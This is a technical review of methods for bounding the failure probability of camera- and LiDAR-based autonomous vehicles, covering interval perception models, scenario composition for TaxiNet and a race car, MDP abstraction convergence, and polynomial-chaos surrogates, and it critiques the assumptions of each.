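Collecting more images narrows a Clopper-Pearson interval, but only around the average error rate in a class. Suppose a car's detector recognises an obstacle with probability 0.62 at 30 metres and 0.38 at 40 metres. If the model treats this whole range as one state, the average is about 0.5. With 10,000 test images, the interval runs from 0.49 to 0.51, which excludes the true rates at both 30 and 40 metres, so a car at 40 metres is less safe than the model predicts. Cleaveland and colleagues point out that earlier perception abstractions, including the TaxiNet analysis with FACT, did not account for this.

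Their own method is for a detector that either reports an obstacle or does not, though they note that it extends to any fixed set of answers. The data are pairs of a true state and the detector's answer. The method has three steps:

1. **Divide the state into bins.** The bins can have equal width or contain equal numbers of images. They do not have to match the states used to model the car's motion.
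2. **Compute an interval for each bin.** Suppose there are m bins, and the analyst accepts a probability ε that the final result is wrong. Each bin then gets a Clopper-Pearson interval at confidence level 1 − ε/m.
3. **Enlarge the interval.** Fit a logistic regression, an S-shaped curve that estimates the detection probability from the state, to the whole data set. Let δ be the difference between the highest and lowest value of this curve within the bin. Subtract δ from the lower limit and add δ to the upper limit.

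The level in step 2 comes from the union bound, under which the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. Each interval misses its bin's average with probability at most ε/m, so the probability that at least one of the m intervals misses is at most m × ε/m = ε, whether or not the misses are independent. For 95% overall confidence with ten bins, each interval needs a level of 99.5%.

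Step 3 subtracts and adds the full δ because the position of the average within the bin's range is unknown. If the true detection probability varies by at most δ across the bin, its value at every point is within δ of the average. Where the enlarged interval extends below zero, the analyst has to replace its lower limit with a small positive number to satisfy the model's definition.

Widening the bins narrows the confidence intervals, because each bin contains more images and ε is divided among fewer bins. But it also increases δ, because the detection probability varies more within each bin. The following calculation illustrates this trade-off for 10,000 images spread evenly over 50 metres, with ε = 0.05. It uses the detection curve from the synthetic experiment described below and a bin centred at 35 metres, where the curve is steepest.

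| Bin width | Images per bin | Margin for limited data | Margin for variation (δ) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 200 | ±0.117 | ±0.025 | ±0.142 |
| 2 m | 400 | ±0.078 | ±0.050 | ±0.128 |
| 5 m | 1,000 | ±0.045 | ±0.124 | ±0.169 |
| 10 m | 2,000 | ±0.029 | ±0.245 | ±0.274 |

Bins of about 2 metres are best here. Even with these, a detection probability of 0.5 becomes a range from 0.37 to 0.63.

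### The guarantee and its key assumption

The theorem of Cleaveland and colleagues covers the complete system, modeled by combining the perception model from the three steps with a conservative model of the controller and the car's motion. With probability at least 1 − ε, the true probability of satisfying the safety property lies between the minimum and maximum computed from the combined model.

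The proof has two parts. If every enlarged interval contains the detection probability at every point in its bin, the combined model can reproduce whatever the real system does at the next step. The union bound then limits the probability that any interval fails. (The last line of the published proof adds up the wrong quantities, but the union bound stated earlier in the article gives the result.)

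All of this assumes that δ, which comes from a fitted curve, is at least as large as the true variation in the bin. Cleaveland and colleagues explain in a footnote that, in practice, the assumption means some choice of the regression's parameters reproduces the true detection probabilities. They report that it has "been largely upheld" in their case studies and leave its theoretical investigation to future work.

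Even that condition does not fully guarantee the assumption. If the true curve is logistic but the fitted one is slightly too flat, δ is slightly too small. The greater risk is that the true curve is not logistic. A logistic curve in one variable only rises or only falls, so it cannot fit a dip where the detector fails at one particular distance.

Suppose a detector recognises an obstacle with probability 0.95 throughout a 5-metre bin, except for one metre in which the obstacle blends into its background and the probability falls to 0.60. The average is 0.88. If the fitted curve changes by only 0.01 across the bin, 4,000 images give an enlarged interval from about 0.86 to 0.90. Under the model, the probability of three missed detections in a row is therefore at most 0.003. For a car that takes those three pictures within the bad metre, the true probability is 0.4³ = 0.064, more than twenty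 times higher.

If the assumption fails, the theorem guarantees nothing about the real system. The stated 95% confidence cannot simply be replaced with a lower figure, because the failure does not come from chance in the sample. More data can make the problem worse by narrowing the interval around the wrong value, which makes it more certain to exclude the true one. The bounds may still turn out to be correct, but that would be an empirical result. The analyst still has a guarantee about the average detection rate in each bin, but this is not enough to guarantee the safety of a car that may spend its critical moments in one part of the bin.

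Analysts can test the assumption by splitting the bins and comparing the measured rates in the parts. This can reveal a wide dip but not one narrower than the parts. To exclude every dip, they would need to know how much the detection probability can change per metre. Bahmani and colleagues mention such limits, called Lipschitz constants, as one way to derive intervals for a system's dynamics. Physical laws may supply such a limit for a car's motion, but there is no comparable law for a camera and a neural network.

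The theorem also assumes, as the confusion-matrix models do, that the test images are representative and that errors are independent. Wider intervals do not in general protect against a violation of either assumption.

### The emergency-braking experiments

Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method on a car approaching a stationary obstacle. When the detector reports the obstacle, the controller checks the time left before a collision at the current speed and an index that compares the remaining distance with the braking distance. It brakes lightly if one of these values is below its threshold and fully if both are. When the detector reports nothing, the car does not brake during that step, even if the detector reported the obstacle a moment earlier. The car is safe if it always stays more than 5 metres from the obstacle.

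In the first experiment, a weighted coin flip took the place of the network, so the true detection probability was known exactly. At a distance of x metres it was

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.1(x − 35))).

This gives detection probabilities of 0.18 at 50 metres, 0.5 at 35 metres and 0.82 at 20 metres. The car started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second and had to stop within 45 metres to stay safe. That requires an average deceleration of 4.4 metres per second squared from the start, when the detector misses the obstacle more than four times out of five.

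The second experiment used the CARLA driving simulator, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle and a version of the YOLO11 image-recognition network as the detector. Cleaveland and colleagues collected 181,000 detection results from 500 runs in which the car approached from about 210 metres away at a constant 6 metres per second. They then ran the complete braking system 500 times, starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of these runs, which gives a 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.70 for the true collision probability, or 0.30 to 0.38 for the safety probability.

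They varied the bin width and compared the full method with three simpler ones. One left out the enlargement in step 3. Another used only the average detection rate in each bin, as in a distance-dependent confusion matrix by Badithela and colleagues. The third took its intervals directly from the logistic regression. PRISM computed the safety bounds for each model.

| Perception model | Synthetic detector | YOLO11 in CARLA |
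|---|---|---|
| Full method | contained the measured safety probability at every bin width | contained its whole 95% interval at every bin width |
| No enlargement | valid only for very small bins | valid only for small bins |
| Bin averages only | similar to the row above, with narrower bounds | never valid |
| Intervals from the regression | almost the same bounds as with the true detection probabilities | invalid for small bins |

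The full method was the only one whose bounds held throughout. The article shows the width of these bounds only in graphs and calls them "quite conservative" for larger bins. In the synthetic experiment, the bounds remained valid when Cleaveland and colleagues multiplied δ by 0.7. This is unsurprising for a smooth curve with evenly spread data, because the average then lies near the middle of the bin's range, so about half of δ would be enough.

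The last row of the table shows that intervals from the logistic regression worked well when the true curve was logistic but failed for small bins in CARLA. Cleaveland and colleagues attribute the failure to a mismatch between the regression and the true detection curve. But the theorem's key assumption, in the practical form given in their footnote, requires the two to match. For YOLO11, then, the evidence that the bounds are conservative comes more from the 500 test runs than from the theorem.

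The sample size is also a problem. The 181,000 results come from 500 runs, or about 362 per run, so the car took a picture roughly every 0.6 metres. A 5-metre bin contains about 4,300 images, but each run contributes eight or nine that show nearly the same scene. The Clopper-Pearson interval treats all 4,300 as independent. If the images from one run almost always gave the same result, there would effectively be only 500 independent observations, and the interval should be about three times as wide. When a result is valid, some of the margin added for variation within the bin may be compensating for this dependence.

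Finally, the cars in CARLA crashed in two runs out of three. The same margins would matter much more for a system that rarely crashes. If a detector misses an obstacle in one image out of a thousand, a margin of 0.01 raises the permitted miss rate from 0.001 to 0.011. The lower bound on safety would still be valid, but it would reflect a detector that misses obstacles eleven times as often as the real one.

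### How tight the bounds can become

Using smaller cells is the obvious way to tighten loose bounds, and *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2026) examines when this works. It considers systems whose equations of motion and random disturbances are fully known, so none of the uncertainty comes from limited data. An abstraction divides the state space into cells and assigns each cell and action a set of possible probability distributions over the next cell. The goal is to choose a controller that maximizes the probability of satisfying a temporal-logic requirement within a fixed number of steps. A recursion that uses the worst distribution at each step gives a lower bound on that probability, and one that uses the best gives an upper bound.

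Their main theorem gives a sufficient condition for the two bounds to converge to the true value as the cells shrink. They measure the distance between two distributions in a set by the average distance probability has to move to turn one into the other. If the largest such distance anywhere in the model goes to zero, the bounds converge, and so does the controller's performance. They do not show that the condition is necessary.

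A common way of building interval MDPs does not meet this condition. For each cell and each group of disturbances, the analyst computes the region that the system can reach in one step. The upper bound for a target cell is the total probability of the disturbance groups whose region touches that cell. The lower bound counts only the groups whose region lies entirely inside it. Suppose one group, with probability 0.5, takes the system into a region that overlaps two goal cells, and another, also with probability 0.5, takes it into a region that overlaps two cells outside the goal. The true probability of reaching the goal is 0.5. But no region lies entirely inside one cell, so all four cells get the interval from 0 to 0.5. These intervals allow the two goal cells to receive all of the probability or none of it, so the bounds on reaching the goal are 0 and 1.

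Smaller cells do not tighten the probability bounds if the motion spreads states apart, as when two cars start together at slightly different speeds. The region reachable from a cell is then always larger than the cell, so on a grid of equal cells it still overlaps more than one. Gracia and Lahijanian use such a counterexample to prove that the bounds can stay at 0 and 1 however fine the grid is.

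They also prove that set-valued MDPs do not have this problem. These models assign a probability to a group of cells and leave open only how that probability is divided within the group. In the example, the two goal cells together receive exactly 0.5, which gives the right answer. As the cells shrink, so do the groups, and the bounds converge.

The difference showed up in a temperature-control problem, where the goal was to bring the temperature between 20.75 and 21.25 degrees within 20 steps. After eight refinements, with 1,280 cells, the set-valued model had narrowed the gap between its lower and upper bounds to within 2%, while the interval model's gap had not improved. For a cart moving in two dimensions, the interval model's lower and upper bounds were practically 0 and 1 over a large part of the space.

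The negative result applies to this way of computing the intervals, not to interval MDPs in general. Gracia and Lahijanian note that, for simpler systems such as linear ones with additive Gaussian noise, earlier methods compute the tightest possible intervals and do converge. The counterexample also does not carry over directly to the braking model of Cleaveland and colleagues. That model uses intervals only for the probabilities of detection and no detection, and it keeps the possible next positions after each outcome together as a set of nondeterministic choices. In this respect it resembles a set-valued MDP.

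The braking model is limited mainly by the amount of data. With a fixed number of images, smaller bins eventually make the bounds worse, as in the table of bin widths above. Halving the total margin requires bins half as wide with four times as many images in each, or about eight times as many images in all. For the example in that table, 80,000 images and 1-metre bins would reduce the best margin from 0.128 to about 0.066. A system with two state variables, such as the taxiing aircraft's position and heading, would need about sixteen times as many images for the same improvement.

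## Separate models for changing environment conditions

An interval can account for an error rate that varies with position inside a bin. Lighting is harder to account for because it is not part of the state. Watson and colleagues sorted TaxiNet images into bright and dark sets and found that the network classifies heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. The single matrix of Păsăreanu and colleagues covers both conditions and gives 70%, which is too low for bright images and too high for dark ones.

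### What the average hides

If the two analyses used the same 11,108 images, about 43% of them must be bright, since 0.43 × 0.9125 + 0.57 × 0.5387 ≈ 0.70. Suppose that three wrong headings in a row take an aircraft off the taxiway, and that errors are independent while the light stays the same.

| Light | Wrong heading | Three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| bright | 0.0875 | 0.0007 |
| dark | 0.461 | 0.098 |
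| pooled | 0.300 | 0.027 |

The probability is 0.0007 on a bright day and 0.098 on a dark one, so the pooled figure is forty times too high for bright days and less than a third of the right value for dark ones. It is also too low on average. If the light does not change during a run and 43% of runs are bright, the overall probability is 0.43 × 0.0007 + 0.57 × 0.098 ≈ 0.056, twice the pooled figure. The pooled model gives a lower value because it picks new light conditions for every image, so bad light rarely lasts.

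The network also makes different mistakes in the dark. When the aircraft was in the centre band and pointing straight ahead, the network gave the correct answer for 964 bright images and reported a left heading for 44. In the dark, it was correct for 499 images and reported a left heading for 621. A controller acting on the reports from the dark images would turn a correctly aligned aircraft to the right more often than it would keep it straight.

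### One chain per condition

Watson and colleagues ask a domain expert to list the environment conditions that matter and to supply test images for every combination of condition and state. They then count the network's answers as before, but separately for each condition e. This gives a perception abstraction α_e for each condition, which they combine with the controller and the dynamics to get a Markov chain with transition matrix P_e. They count position and heading as a pair, so they no longer need to assume that errors in the two are independent.

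A scenario is a pair (e, H), meaning that condition e holds for H steps. In the TaxiNet study H is 20. To describe what a scenario does, Watson and colleagues compute P_e^H, the matrix of transition probabilities over H steps, and separate the error state from the safe ones. This gives a summary (A, b):

- A(s, s′) is the probability that an aircraft starting in safe state s is in safe state s′ after H steps.
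- b(s) is the probability that an aircraft starting in s reaches the error state at some point during those steps.

Because the error state is absorbing, b also includes aircraft that enter it early. If the row vector x gives the probability of each starting state, the error probability is x·b. The vector xA gives the probability of ending in each safe state, and these probabilities add up to 1 − x·b.

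Now let a scenario with summary (A1, b1) be followed by one with summary (A2, b2). The aircraft fails during the first with probability x·b1. Otherwise it enters the second with probabilities xA1, fails there with probability xA1b2, and ends in the safe states with probabilities xA1A2. The summary of the sequence is therefore

(A1A2, b1 + A1b2).

The rule requires both scenarios to use the same set of states. An analyst can apply it repeatedly to build a sequence of any length from a few stored summaries.

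### A two-state example

The three-state example from the opening section has two safe states, "centred" and "drifting", and error rates of 0.1 for a needless correction and 0.2 for a missed drift. Suppose these rates are averages over two equally common conditions. In bright light the rates are 0.02 and 0.1, and in the dark they are 0.18 and 0.3. The summaries below use H = 2.

| Condition | Start | Ends centred | Ends drifting | Error (b) |
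|---|---|---|---|---|
| bright | centred | 0.9784 | 0.0196 | 0.002 |
| bright | drifting | 0.8820 | 0.0180 | 0.100 |
| dark | centred | 0.7984 | 0.1476 | 0.054 |
| dark | drifting | 0.5740 | 0.1260 | 0.300 |

For an aircraft that starts centred and meets two bright steps followed by two dark ones, the composition rule gives

0.002 + 0.9784 × 0.054 + 0.0196 × 0.300 ≈ 0.061.

With the dark steps first, the result is

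0.054 + 0.7984 × 0.002 + 0.1476 × 0.100 ≈ 0.070.

The order matters because a dark spell often leaves the aircraft drifting. If the dark spell comes first, some of the resulting failures occur in the next two steps and are counted. If it comes last, the aircraft is still drifting with probability 0.147 when the calculation stops, so any later failures are not counted.

The error probability is 0.141 after four dark steps and 0.006 after four bright steps. The pooled model gives 0.056, which is lower than the error probability for any sequence that contains a dark period.

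### Bounds over starting distributions

Engineers rarely know exactly where an aircraft will start. They may know only, for instance, that it is centred with probability at least 0.9. Forward analysis finds the highest error probability consistent with what they know. It maximises x·b over all vectors x whose entries are non-negative, add up to 1 and satisfy the engineers' conditions. If these conditions are linear inequalities, the problem is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. In the example, the worst permitted case for two bright steps and two dark ones is that the aircraft starts out drifting with probability 0.1, which raises the error probability from 0.061 to 0.070.

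Watson and colleagues applied forward analysis to TaxiNet for two scenarios of 20 steps each. Both leaving the taxiway and turning too far count as errors. For the first column of results, they assumed a probability of at least 0.9 that the aircraft starts in the centre band pointing straight ahead. For the second, they assumed the same minimum probability that it starts in one of the three middle bands, with any heading.

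| Sequence | Centred and straight | Three middle bands |
|---|---|---|
| bright, bright | 0.030 | 0.099 |
| bright, dark | 0.323 | 0.371 |
| dark, bright | 0.368 | 0.570 |
| dark, dark | 0.551 | 0.694 |
| pooled, pooled | 0.307 | 0.462 |

In the first column, the pooled model overstates the risk in constant bright light tenfold and understates it for every sequence with a dark scenario. Most of the 0.030 for constant bright light comes from the starting condition. Over 40 bright steps, the error probability is 0.009 for an aircraft that is certain to start centred and straight, and 0.221 for one that starts in the far-right band pointing right. The linear program assigns the free tenth of the starting probability to the second case, which gives the total: 0.9 × 0.009 + 0.1 × 0.221 = 0.030.

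(The article has a further column for starts on the far right, which cannot be correct. It gives 0.613 for 40 dark steps, although one such start already has an error probability of 0.829 after 20. The column's value for constant bright light matches a start on the far left.)

Backward analysis starts from the largest acceptable error probability ε and finds every starting distribution x that satisfies x·b ≤ ε. In the example with two bright steps and two dark ones, a limit of 0.08 allows a probability of up to 0.21 that the aircraft is drifting at the start. For TaxiNet, seven of the fifteen starting states keep the error probability below 0.05 over 40 bright steps. In the dark, no starting state keeps it below 0.25 even over 20 steps.

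### Conditions in an unknown order

Both analyses need a fixed sequence of scenarios, but cloud cover can't be fixed in advance. Watson and colleagues therefore add what they call acceleration rules, which bound the error probability for sequences not known in advance. The rules use statements of the form {φ} C {ψ} {ε}, where C is a scenario and φ and ψ are conditions on probability distributions. Such a statement means that, from any starting distribution that satisfies φ, the error probability during C is at most ε and, if no error occurs, the final distribution over the safe states, xA / (1 − x·b), satisfies ψ.

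- Rule 1 covers two scenarios in a known order. It requires such a statement for each, with bounds ε and ε′, and the condition guaranteed after the first must imply the one required before the second. The error probability is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)(1 − ε′).
- Rule 2 covers k repetitions of one scenario. It requires a φ that is invariant, meaning that if it holds before the scenario, it holds again afterwards. The bound is 1 − (1 − ε)^k.
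- Rule 3 covers any sequence of k scenarios drawn from a list. It requires one φ that is invariant under every scenario on the list and one ε that is valid for all of them. The bound is again 1 − (1 − ε)^k.

In the two-state example, "drifting with probability at most 0.16" is invariant under both conditions. Starting from 0.16, the probability that the aircraft is drifting, given that it has not failed, is 0.159 after two dark steps and 0.02 after two bright steps. The largest error probability in one scenario is 0.84 × 0.054 + 0.16 × 0.3 ≈ 0.093. Rule 3 therefore bounds the probability of an error over ten scenarios, in any order, by 1 − 0.907^10 ≈ 0.62.

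A condition that every distribution satisfies is always invariant, but using it means ε must be the largest entry in any b. In the example, that entry is 0.3, which raises the bound for ten scenarios to 0.97. To find a smaller ε, Watson and colleagues pick a value and let φ be the condition that x·b is at most ε for every scenario on the list. They use Z3, an automatic solver for logical and arithmetic constraints, to test whether φ is invariant, and try a higher ε if it is not.

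For TaxiNet in bright light alone, the search succeeds with ε = 0.01, which gives a bound of 0.096 for ten scenarios. For any mixture of bright and dark, it succeeds with ε = 0.306, which gives a bound of 0.52 for two scenarios and 0.84 for five. An aircraft that is certain to start centred and straight satisfies the corresponding φ, because its error probability over 20 dark steps is 0.301. The looser start in the table above does not always satisfy φ, because the error probability is 0.354 when the free tenth of the probability is on the worst state.

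The environment conditions can change in any order, but because φ describes a distribution, the next condition must not depend on the aircraft's position. Suppose a hangar shades only the right side of the taxiway. The aircraft that enter the dark are then mostly those on the right, and their distribution may violate φ even if the distribution over all aircraft satisfies it. Replacing φ with a condition that every distribution satisfies would cover this case, but the bound would be much weaker.

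### The model race car

The other case study concerns F1Tenth, a competition for small autonomous race cars. The car senses the walls with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. Each scan in this study consists of 21 numbers. A network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons estimates the car's state from the scan. Watson and colleagues trained it on 1,000 simulated scans for each state and type of track segment, and measured its errors on a second set of the same size.

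The environment conditions are the track segments: left turn, right turn and straight. Unlike the lighting on a taxiway, they change the dynamics and the controller as well as the network's error rates. The model has 15 sideways positions, 17 lengthwise positions, 8 headings and 30 time steps, which makes 61,200 combinations, though many positions lie outside the track. At each step the car may turn by 45 degrees and then moves one cell. It fails if it hits a wall or does not complete the segment in 30 steps.

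The following are the highest error probabilities when the car starts in the middle of the track facing forward with probability at least 0.9, and otherwise starts close to that position and direction.

| Track | Error probability |
|---|---|
| four straights | 0.00 |
| right, straight, straight, right | 0.060 |
| four right turns | 0.069 |
| four left turns | 0.338 |
| right, straight, straight, left | 0.514 |

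Watson and colleagues conclude that a designer might accept the car for clockwise loops but not for anticlockwise ones. The last row is more surprising because a track with one left turn is riskier than a track with four. Probably the car leaves the right turn in positions from which it handles a left turn badly. When the car starts on the right side of the track with probability at least 0.9, it fails on a track with four left turns with probability up to 0.804. Multiplying one failure rate per segment would miss this effect, but the matrix A carries it from one segment to the next.

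Rule 3 gives much weaker results here. Straights alone have ε = 0, so in the model the car can drive any number of them without error. With right turns and straights in any order, ε is 0.13, which gives a bound of 0.43 for four segments, compared with 0.069 for four right turns in the table. Allowing left turns as well raises ε to 0.74 and gives a bound of 0.93 for just two segments. Because the models are so coarse, Watson and colleagues advise taking the computed probabilities "with a grain of salt" and using them to find trends.

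The method builds on *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021), which also divided tracks into segments. They proved that a simulated car starting anywhere in a segment's entry region reaches its exit region safely, and that every exit region leads into the entry region of whatever segment comes next. Their proof gives certainty instead of a probability. It also covers cases where the car misjudges what kind of segment it is in, whereas the model of Watson and colleagues assumes that the controller always knows the segment.

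### Running times

Computing all the summaries on one laptop core took 80 seconds for TaxiNet and 361 seconds for the race car. The linear programs for all the forward analyses then took less than 0.2 seconds in total.

PRISM can also compute the error probability for every starting state from one large model of a whole sequence. This took 7 seconds for two bright TaxiNet scenarios, so PRISM is faster for short sequences. It took 482 seconds for 64 bright scenarios in a row, while the stored summaries need only a few more matrix multiplications. PRISM's parametric mode, which derives a formula for the result, took 7 seconds for one bright scenario and ran out of its default 1 GB of memory for two.

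Most of the 80 seconds is probably avoidable. Watson and colleagues compute the TaxiNet summaries with a separate PRISM query for each pair of starting and final states. The same numbers are the entries of a 16-by-16 matrix raised to the 20th power, which a laptop can compute in well under a second.

### Composing simulation runs

*Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (Pomalapally, Raeesi et al., 2026) also combines scenarios, but without abstractions. It simulates a car on each type of road segment separately and stores the runs. To estimate what happens at an intersection after a straight road, it reuses the stored intersection runs and weights each one. The weight is the probability density of the run's starting state among cars leaving the straight road, divided by the density of that state among the starting states of the stored runs. These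 weights replace the matrix A, which is not available because the states are continuous.

Pomalapally and colleagues tested a neural driving policy on seven combined routes and four requirements, such as never staying below a certain speed for more than three steps. For each of the 28 pairs, they compared their estimate with one from 1,000 simulations of the whole route. The estimates differed by 0.039 on average. Sampling error explains part of this difference, since 1,000 runs leave a margin of up to about ±0.03. The largest difference was 0.116, on a route that visits three segments in random order. They attribute it to a mismatch between the states in which cars leave one segment and those in which the stored runs of the next begin. If these sets of states hardly overlap, no weighting can correct the estimate.

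The method saves computation through reuse. With fifteen minutes of simulation for each segment type, it produced on average 14.6 times as many runs as simulating whole routes for fifteen minutes. When the fifteen minutes was divided among the four segment types, the method was no more accurate than direct simulation.

### Listing the conditions

Each new condition requires a labelled set of images for every state. Splitting TaxiNet's 398 far-left images evenly among three headings and two kinds of light leaves about 66 per group, and a mistake that never occurs in 66 images could still have a true rate of 5%. Watson and colleagues use the measured frequencies without confidence intervals, so their bounds do not account for this sampling error.

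The number of models needed grows quickly when conditions interact. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) identifies fog density and the height of the sun as the weather factors that most affect object detection, and finds the least reliable results when dense fog and a low sun coincide. Separate matrices for fog and for low sun would not cover that combination. In another of its tests, a car travelling at 30 miles per hour in good weather might have detected a partly hidden stop sign too late to stop. Three levels of fog, three heights of the sun and two degrees of occlusion make 18 conditions, so a system with 15 states would need 270 sets of images.

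It is also not obvious which conditions belong on the list. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested another version of TaxiNet in a flight simulator. In about 4,000 runs with varied weather, times of day and starting positions, the aircraft reached the centre line and stayed near it in only 55% and left the runway in 9%. The network did very well at noon, when the light was brightest, but poorly between 2 and 3 p.m. under a clear sky. The cause was the aircraft's own shadow, which moves across the picture in the afternoon. When Fremont and colleagues switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. The aircraft also veered off the runway where another runway crosses it and hides the markings.

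Dividing the images into bright and dark would have missed both problems. The shadow occurs in bright images, where good results from noon would dilute its effect, and the crossing can occur in any light. Darkness also does not always make performance worse. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) maps the starting positions from which a TaxiNet controller fails, and finds that from some of them the aircraft fails in the morning but not at night.

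Fremont and colleagues retrained the network on more varied images, and its performance then no longer depended on the time of day or the clouds. Separate matrices for different lighting conditions would add little for such a network. However, the first attempt at retraining did not fix the failures at the crossing.

Scenarios also treat conditions as distinct and fixed for H steps, whereas dusk falls gradually and a cloud can arrive halfway through a scenario. Shorter scenarios allow more frequent changes, but Rule 3 then multiplies more factors. Watson and colleagues leave gradual changes to future work. Akinwande and colleagues avoid a finite list of conditions by giving their image generator continuous variables for the environment, though these can represent only the kinds of variation the generator has learned.

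The bounds do not apply to conditions missing from the list. Rule 3 covers any order of bright and dark, but an aircraft that taxis into fog follows a chain that nobody has measured, and its error probability may be higher than any bound computed from the bright and dark chains. The analyst can detect this only by checking the model against data from the new conditions, as *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* proposes.

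## Regression and set-valued models for continuous outputs

The models described so far sort the network's outputs into a few classes. TaxiNet, however, estimates a distance in metres, and sorting that estimate into bands discards information that a controller uses. Estimates of 1.7 and 4.7 metres fall into the same 3.2-metre band, but the steering rule of Katz and colleagues turns the wheel almost three times as far for 4.7 metres as for 1.7.

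A regression model keeps the output as a number. For each true state, it can predict either a probability distribution over estimates or a set of estimates. Analysts can calculate a failure probability from a distribution or use a set to determine which errors the controller tolerates.

### Fitting a distribution

Joshi, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *GAS*, take the first approach. Their main example is a small farm robot that drives between two rows of crops. Neural networks estimate its heading and its distance from the midline from a camera image. The robot fails if it strays more than 0.228 metres from the midline, where it hits the plants, or turns more than 30 degrees away from it, where the estimates become very inaccurate. GAS builds a surrogate for this robot in three stages:

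1. **Model the perception error.** Choose a grid of 11 by 11 true states within the safe region. At each one, render 350 images with randomly chosen crops, growth stages and lighting, run the networks on them, and compute the mean and covariance of the estimates. Then fit polynomials that predict these values for any state between the grid points.
2. **Put the error model into the vehicle model.** For a single output, the estimate becomes z = μ(x) + σ(x)·n, where μ is the predicted mean, σ the predicted standard deviation, and n a random number from the standard normal distribution. The controller and the equations of motion stay as they were.
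3. **Replace the whole vehicle model with one polynomial.** Its inputs are the present heading and distance and two random numbers, one for each estimate. Its outputs are the heading and distance one time step later.

To estimate the probability of staying safe, GAS starts 10,000 simulated robots, applies the polynomial to each for 100 steps with new random numbers every time, and counts those that never leave the safe region.

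Stage 2 assumes that the estimates at each true state follow a normal distribution. Joshi and colleagues support this with photographs from a real cornfield, on which the networks' errors closely fit a bell curve. But errors pooled over many positions can look normal without being normal at each position. Rare large errors are a particular problem. Suppose that 99% of the errors at some position have a standard deviation of 2 centimetres and the other 1% put the robot 30 centimetres too far to one side. An error of more than 20 centimetres then occurs about once in a hundred images, but a normal distribution with the same mean and variance, whose standard deviation is 3.6 centimetres, gives it a probability of less than one in ten million.

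### Polynomial chaos in one variable

Stage 3 uses generalized polynomial chaos, which approximates a function of random inputs with a polynomial that is accurate for the likely values of those inputs.

Take a single input X with a standard normal distribution and the function sin X, since sines appear in the equations of motion. The building blocks for this distribution are the Hermite polynomials

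H₀ = 1, H₁ = x, H₂ = x² − 1, H₃ = x³ − 3x, and so on.

These are orthogonal, which means that the average of H_i(X)·H_j(X) is zero whenever i and j differ. Each coefficient can therefore be computed separately. For a function f, it is

c_i = E[f(X)·H_i(X)] / E[H_i(X)²],

where E stands for the average over X. For the sine, c₀ and c₂ are zero by symmetry, c₁ is 0.607 and c₃ is −0.101. The approximation of degree 3 is therefore

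sin x ≈ 0.607x − 0.101(x³ − 3x) = 0.910x − 0.101x³.

No other polynomial of degree 3 has a smaller mean squared error under this distribution. The typical error here is about 0.06.

For a vehicle model, these averages can't be worked out by hand, so Gaussian quadrature replaces each one with a weighted sum of the function's values at a few well-chosen points. For one standard normal input, the four points are ±0.742, with weight 0.454 each, and ±2.334, with weight 0.046 each. These four evaluations give c₁ ≈ 0.610, close to the exact value of 0.607.

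With several independent inputs, each building block is a product of such polynomials, one for each input. The farm robot's surrogate has four inputs and a total degree of at most 4, so it has 70 terms. GAS finds their coefficients by evaluating the vehicle model from stage 2 at 624 points. The number of terms grows quickly with the number of inputs, so larger systems require a shortened polynomial.

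The approximation is much less accurate for unlikely inputs. At x = 1 the polynomial gives 0.81, close to the true sine of 0.84, but at x = 4 it gives −2.83 instead of −0.76. This matters for GAS because failures happen at the edge of the safe region, where the robot's states have little weight in the fit. Joshi and colleagues weight the states using normal distributions centred on the midline, with the edge three standard deviations away, so a state at the edge in one variable has only about one ninetieth of the weight of a central one.

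Polynomials also fit sharp corners poorly, such as where a steering command reaches its limit. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that this can cause a systematic bias, which they can reduce but not eliminate. They prove that the surrogate converges to the original system as the number of grid points, the number of images and the degrees of the polynomials increase. The proof requires normally distributed estimates, a mean and covariance that vary smoothly with the state, and a differentiable controller. It gives no error bound for a surrogate of a particular size. The estimated safety probability can be too high or too low, so the surrogate is not conservative.

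### Five scenarios and the time saved

Joshi and colleagues compared GAS with Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the original system repeatedly. Besides the farm robot, they tested a cart on a straight and on a curved path. The cart uses LaneNet, a neural network that detects lane markings, and its images include pedestrians, other carts and skid marks, in light from midday to dusk. The other two scenarios use ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose controller is either a lookup table or a neural network trained to replace the table. The controller receives the true state, so these two scenarios test a replacement for the controller and not for perception.

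| Scenario | Time steps (of 100) without a significant difference | Typical difference in safety probability | Monte Carlo time | GAS time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm robot | 99 | 0.004 | 19.5 h | 8.5 h |
| Cart, straight path | 97 | 0.001 | 6.8 h | 3.3 h |
| Cart, curved path | 98 | 0.001 | 6.5 h | 3.1 h |
| Aircraft, lookup table | 100 | 0.007 | 8.0 s | 1.1 s |
| Aircraft, neural network | 100 | 0.003 | 10.7 s | 1.2 s |

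The safety probabilities agree well, but each Monte Carlo estimate comes from only 1,000 runs. If the true safety probability were 0.95, GAS could be wrong by more than 0.01 without a statistically significant difference. The comparison also provides little information about failures rarer than one in a thousand.

The surrogate and original carts can agree on safety but still behave differently. On the straight path, the surrogate cart ends up 16 centimetres from the centre on average, compared with 8 centimetres for the original. Joshi and colleagues explain that the two settle at slightly different points well inside the safe region. The two carts match more closely in the early steps, when more carts are in danger of leaving that region.

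The reported average speedup is 3.7 times, but the aircraft scenarios, which already took only seconds, raise this figure. In the three scenarios with images, GAS was 2.1 to 2.3 times faster. Nearly all the time is spent rendering and processing images. For the farm robot, GAS uses 121 × 350 = 42,350 images, compared with 100,000 for 1,000 simulation runs of 100 steps. The saving is much larger for longer simulations or more runs, because GAS needs no further images for them. It is even larger when engineers change only the controller, because they can reuse the perception model and get new results within seconds.

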